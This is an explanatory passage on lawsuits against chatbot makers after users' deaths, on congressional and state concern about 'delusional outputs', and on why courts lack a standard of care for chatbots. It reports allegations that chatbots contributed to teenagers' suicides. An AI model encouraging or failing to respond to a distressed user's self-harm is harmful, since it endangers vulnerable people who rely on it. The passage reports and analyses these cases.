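Families have sued companies after relatives who had used their chatbots died. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, claiming that its chatbot had contributed to his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue, including the claim that the app was a defective product. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his death, and others followed. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused it.

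Moore and colleagues report that the US Congress held five hearings in 2025 that covered chatbots' risks to mental health, and that 42 states demanded protection from "delusional outputs".

Lawsuits are poor evidence of how often harm occurs, because only the worst cases reach a court and many claims are never tested. They are also hard to win. A family has to show that the chatbot's replies affected the outcome for someone who may already have been very ill, and that the company could reasonably have prevented the death. A court would judge a therapist by what a competent colleague would have done, but there is no agreed equivalent for a chatbot. Audits may gradually establish one. If most leading models ask a distressed user directly about suicide, a company whose chatbot doesn't will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected this of it.
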